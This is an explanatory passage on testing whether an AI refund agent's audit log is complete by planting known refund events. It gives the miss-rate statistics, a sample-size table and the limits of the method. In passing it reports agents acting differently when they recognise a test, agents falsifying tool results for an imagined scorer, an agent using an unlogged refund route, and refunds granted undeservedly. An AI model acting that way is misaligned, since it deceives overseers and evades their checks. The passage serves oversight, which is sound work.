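A planted event is one that a tester causes on purpose to see whether it reaches the log. The tester should not belong to the team that runs the agent. For the refund agent, the tester could place 300 one-euro orders under invented names over several weeks and ask for refunds to the retailer's own cards. The tester keeps a private list of the order numbers and times, then looks for each refund in the log.

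If the log misses a share p of events, and each event has the same independent chance of going missing, the chance that all n planted events arrive is:

`P(none missed) = (1 − p)^n`

With a miss rate of 1 per cent and 300 events, this is 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9 per cent. A log that bad would therefore pass only about one test in twenty. If the tester finds all 300, the retailer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of events. Stricter limits quickly become expensive:

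| Miss rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Planted events needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A clean result doesn't prove that the log is complete. If a fault loses one entry in 200, there is still a 22 per cent chance that all 300 planted events arrive. If one planted event goes missing, the upper limit on the loss rate rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the retailer should find the cause before testing again. If the retailer simply repeats the test until it comes out clean, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

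The calculation applies to real events only if the planted ones resemble them. Planting 300 ordinary refunds doesn't test whether refusals or timeouts are logged, because different code may log those. If the tester spreads the 300 over ten types of event, there are only 30 of each, and the upper limit for any one type is 9.5 per cent. It would make sense to plant mostly the types of event whose absence from the log would do the most harm, such as payments that time out.

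Missing entries aren't independent, because logs often lose them in bunches, for instance when a disk fills up or a server restarts. A test on a quiet Sunday would probably not reveal that the harness drops entries on the busiest day before Christmas. Testing should therefore include busy periods and deliberate restarts.

A model that recognises a test email might explain itself more carefully than usual in its notes on its reasons, though this wouldn't affect the entries that the harness writes. The agents in the July attack even falsified tool results for an imagined scorer. Test emails should therefore be hard to tell from real ones. The retailer could make them by changing the names and order numbers in old emails.

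Testers can plant events only on routes they know about. If the agent has found another way to issue refunds, all 300 events may reach the log while real payments go unrecorded, and only the comparison with the payment service's ledger would reveal them. The test also can't show whether the log records the right things. A planted email that mentions a lawyer would be logged like any other, but a tester who didn't already suspect the word would learn nothing about the undeserved refunds.
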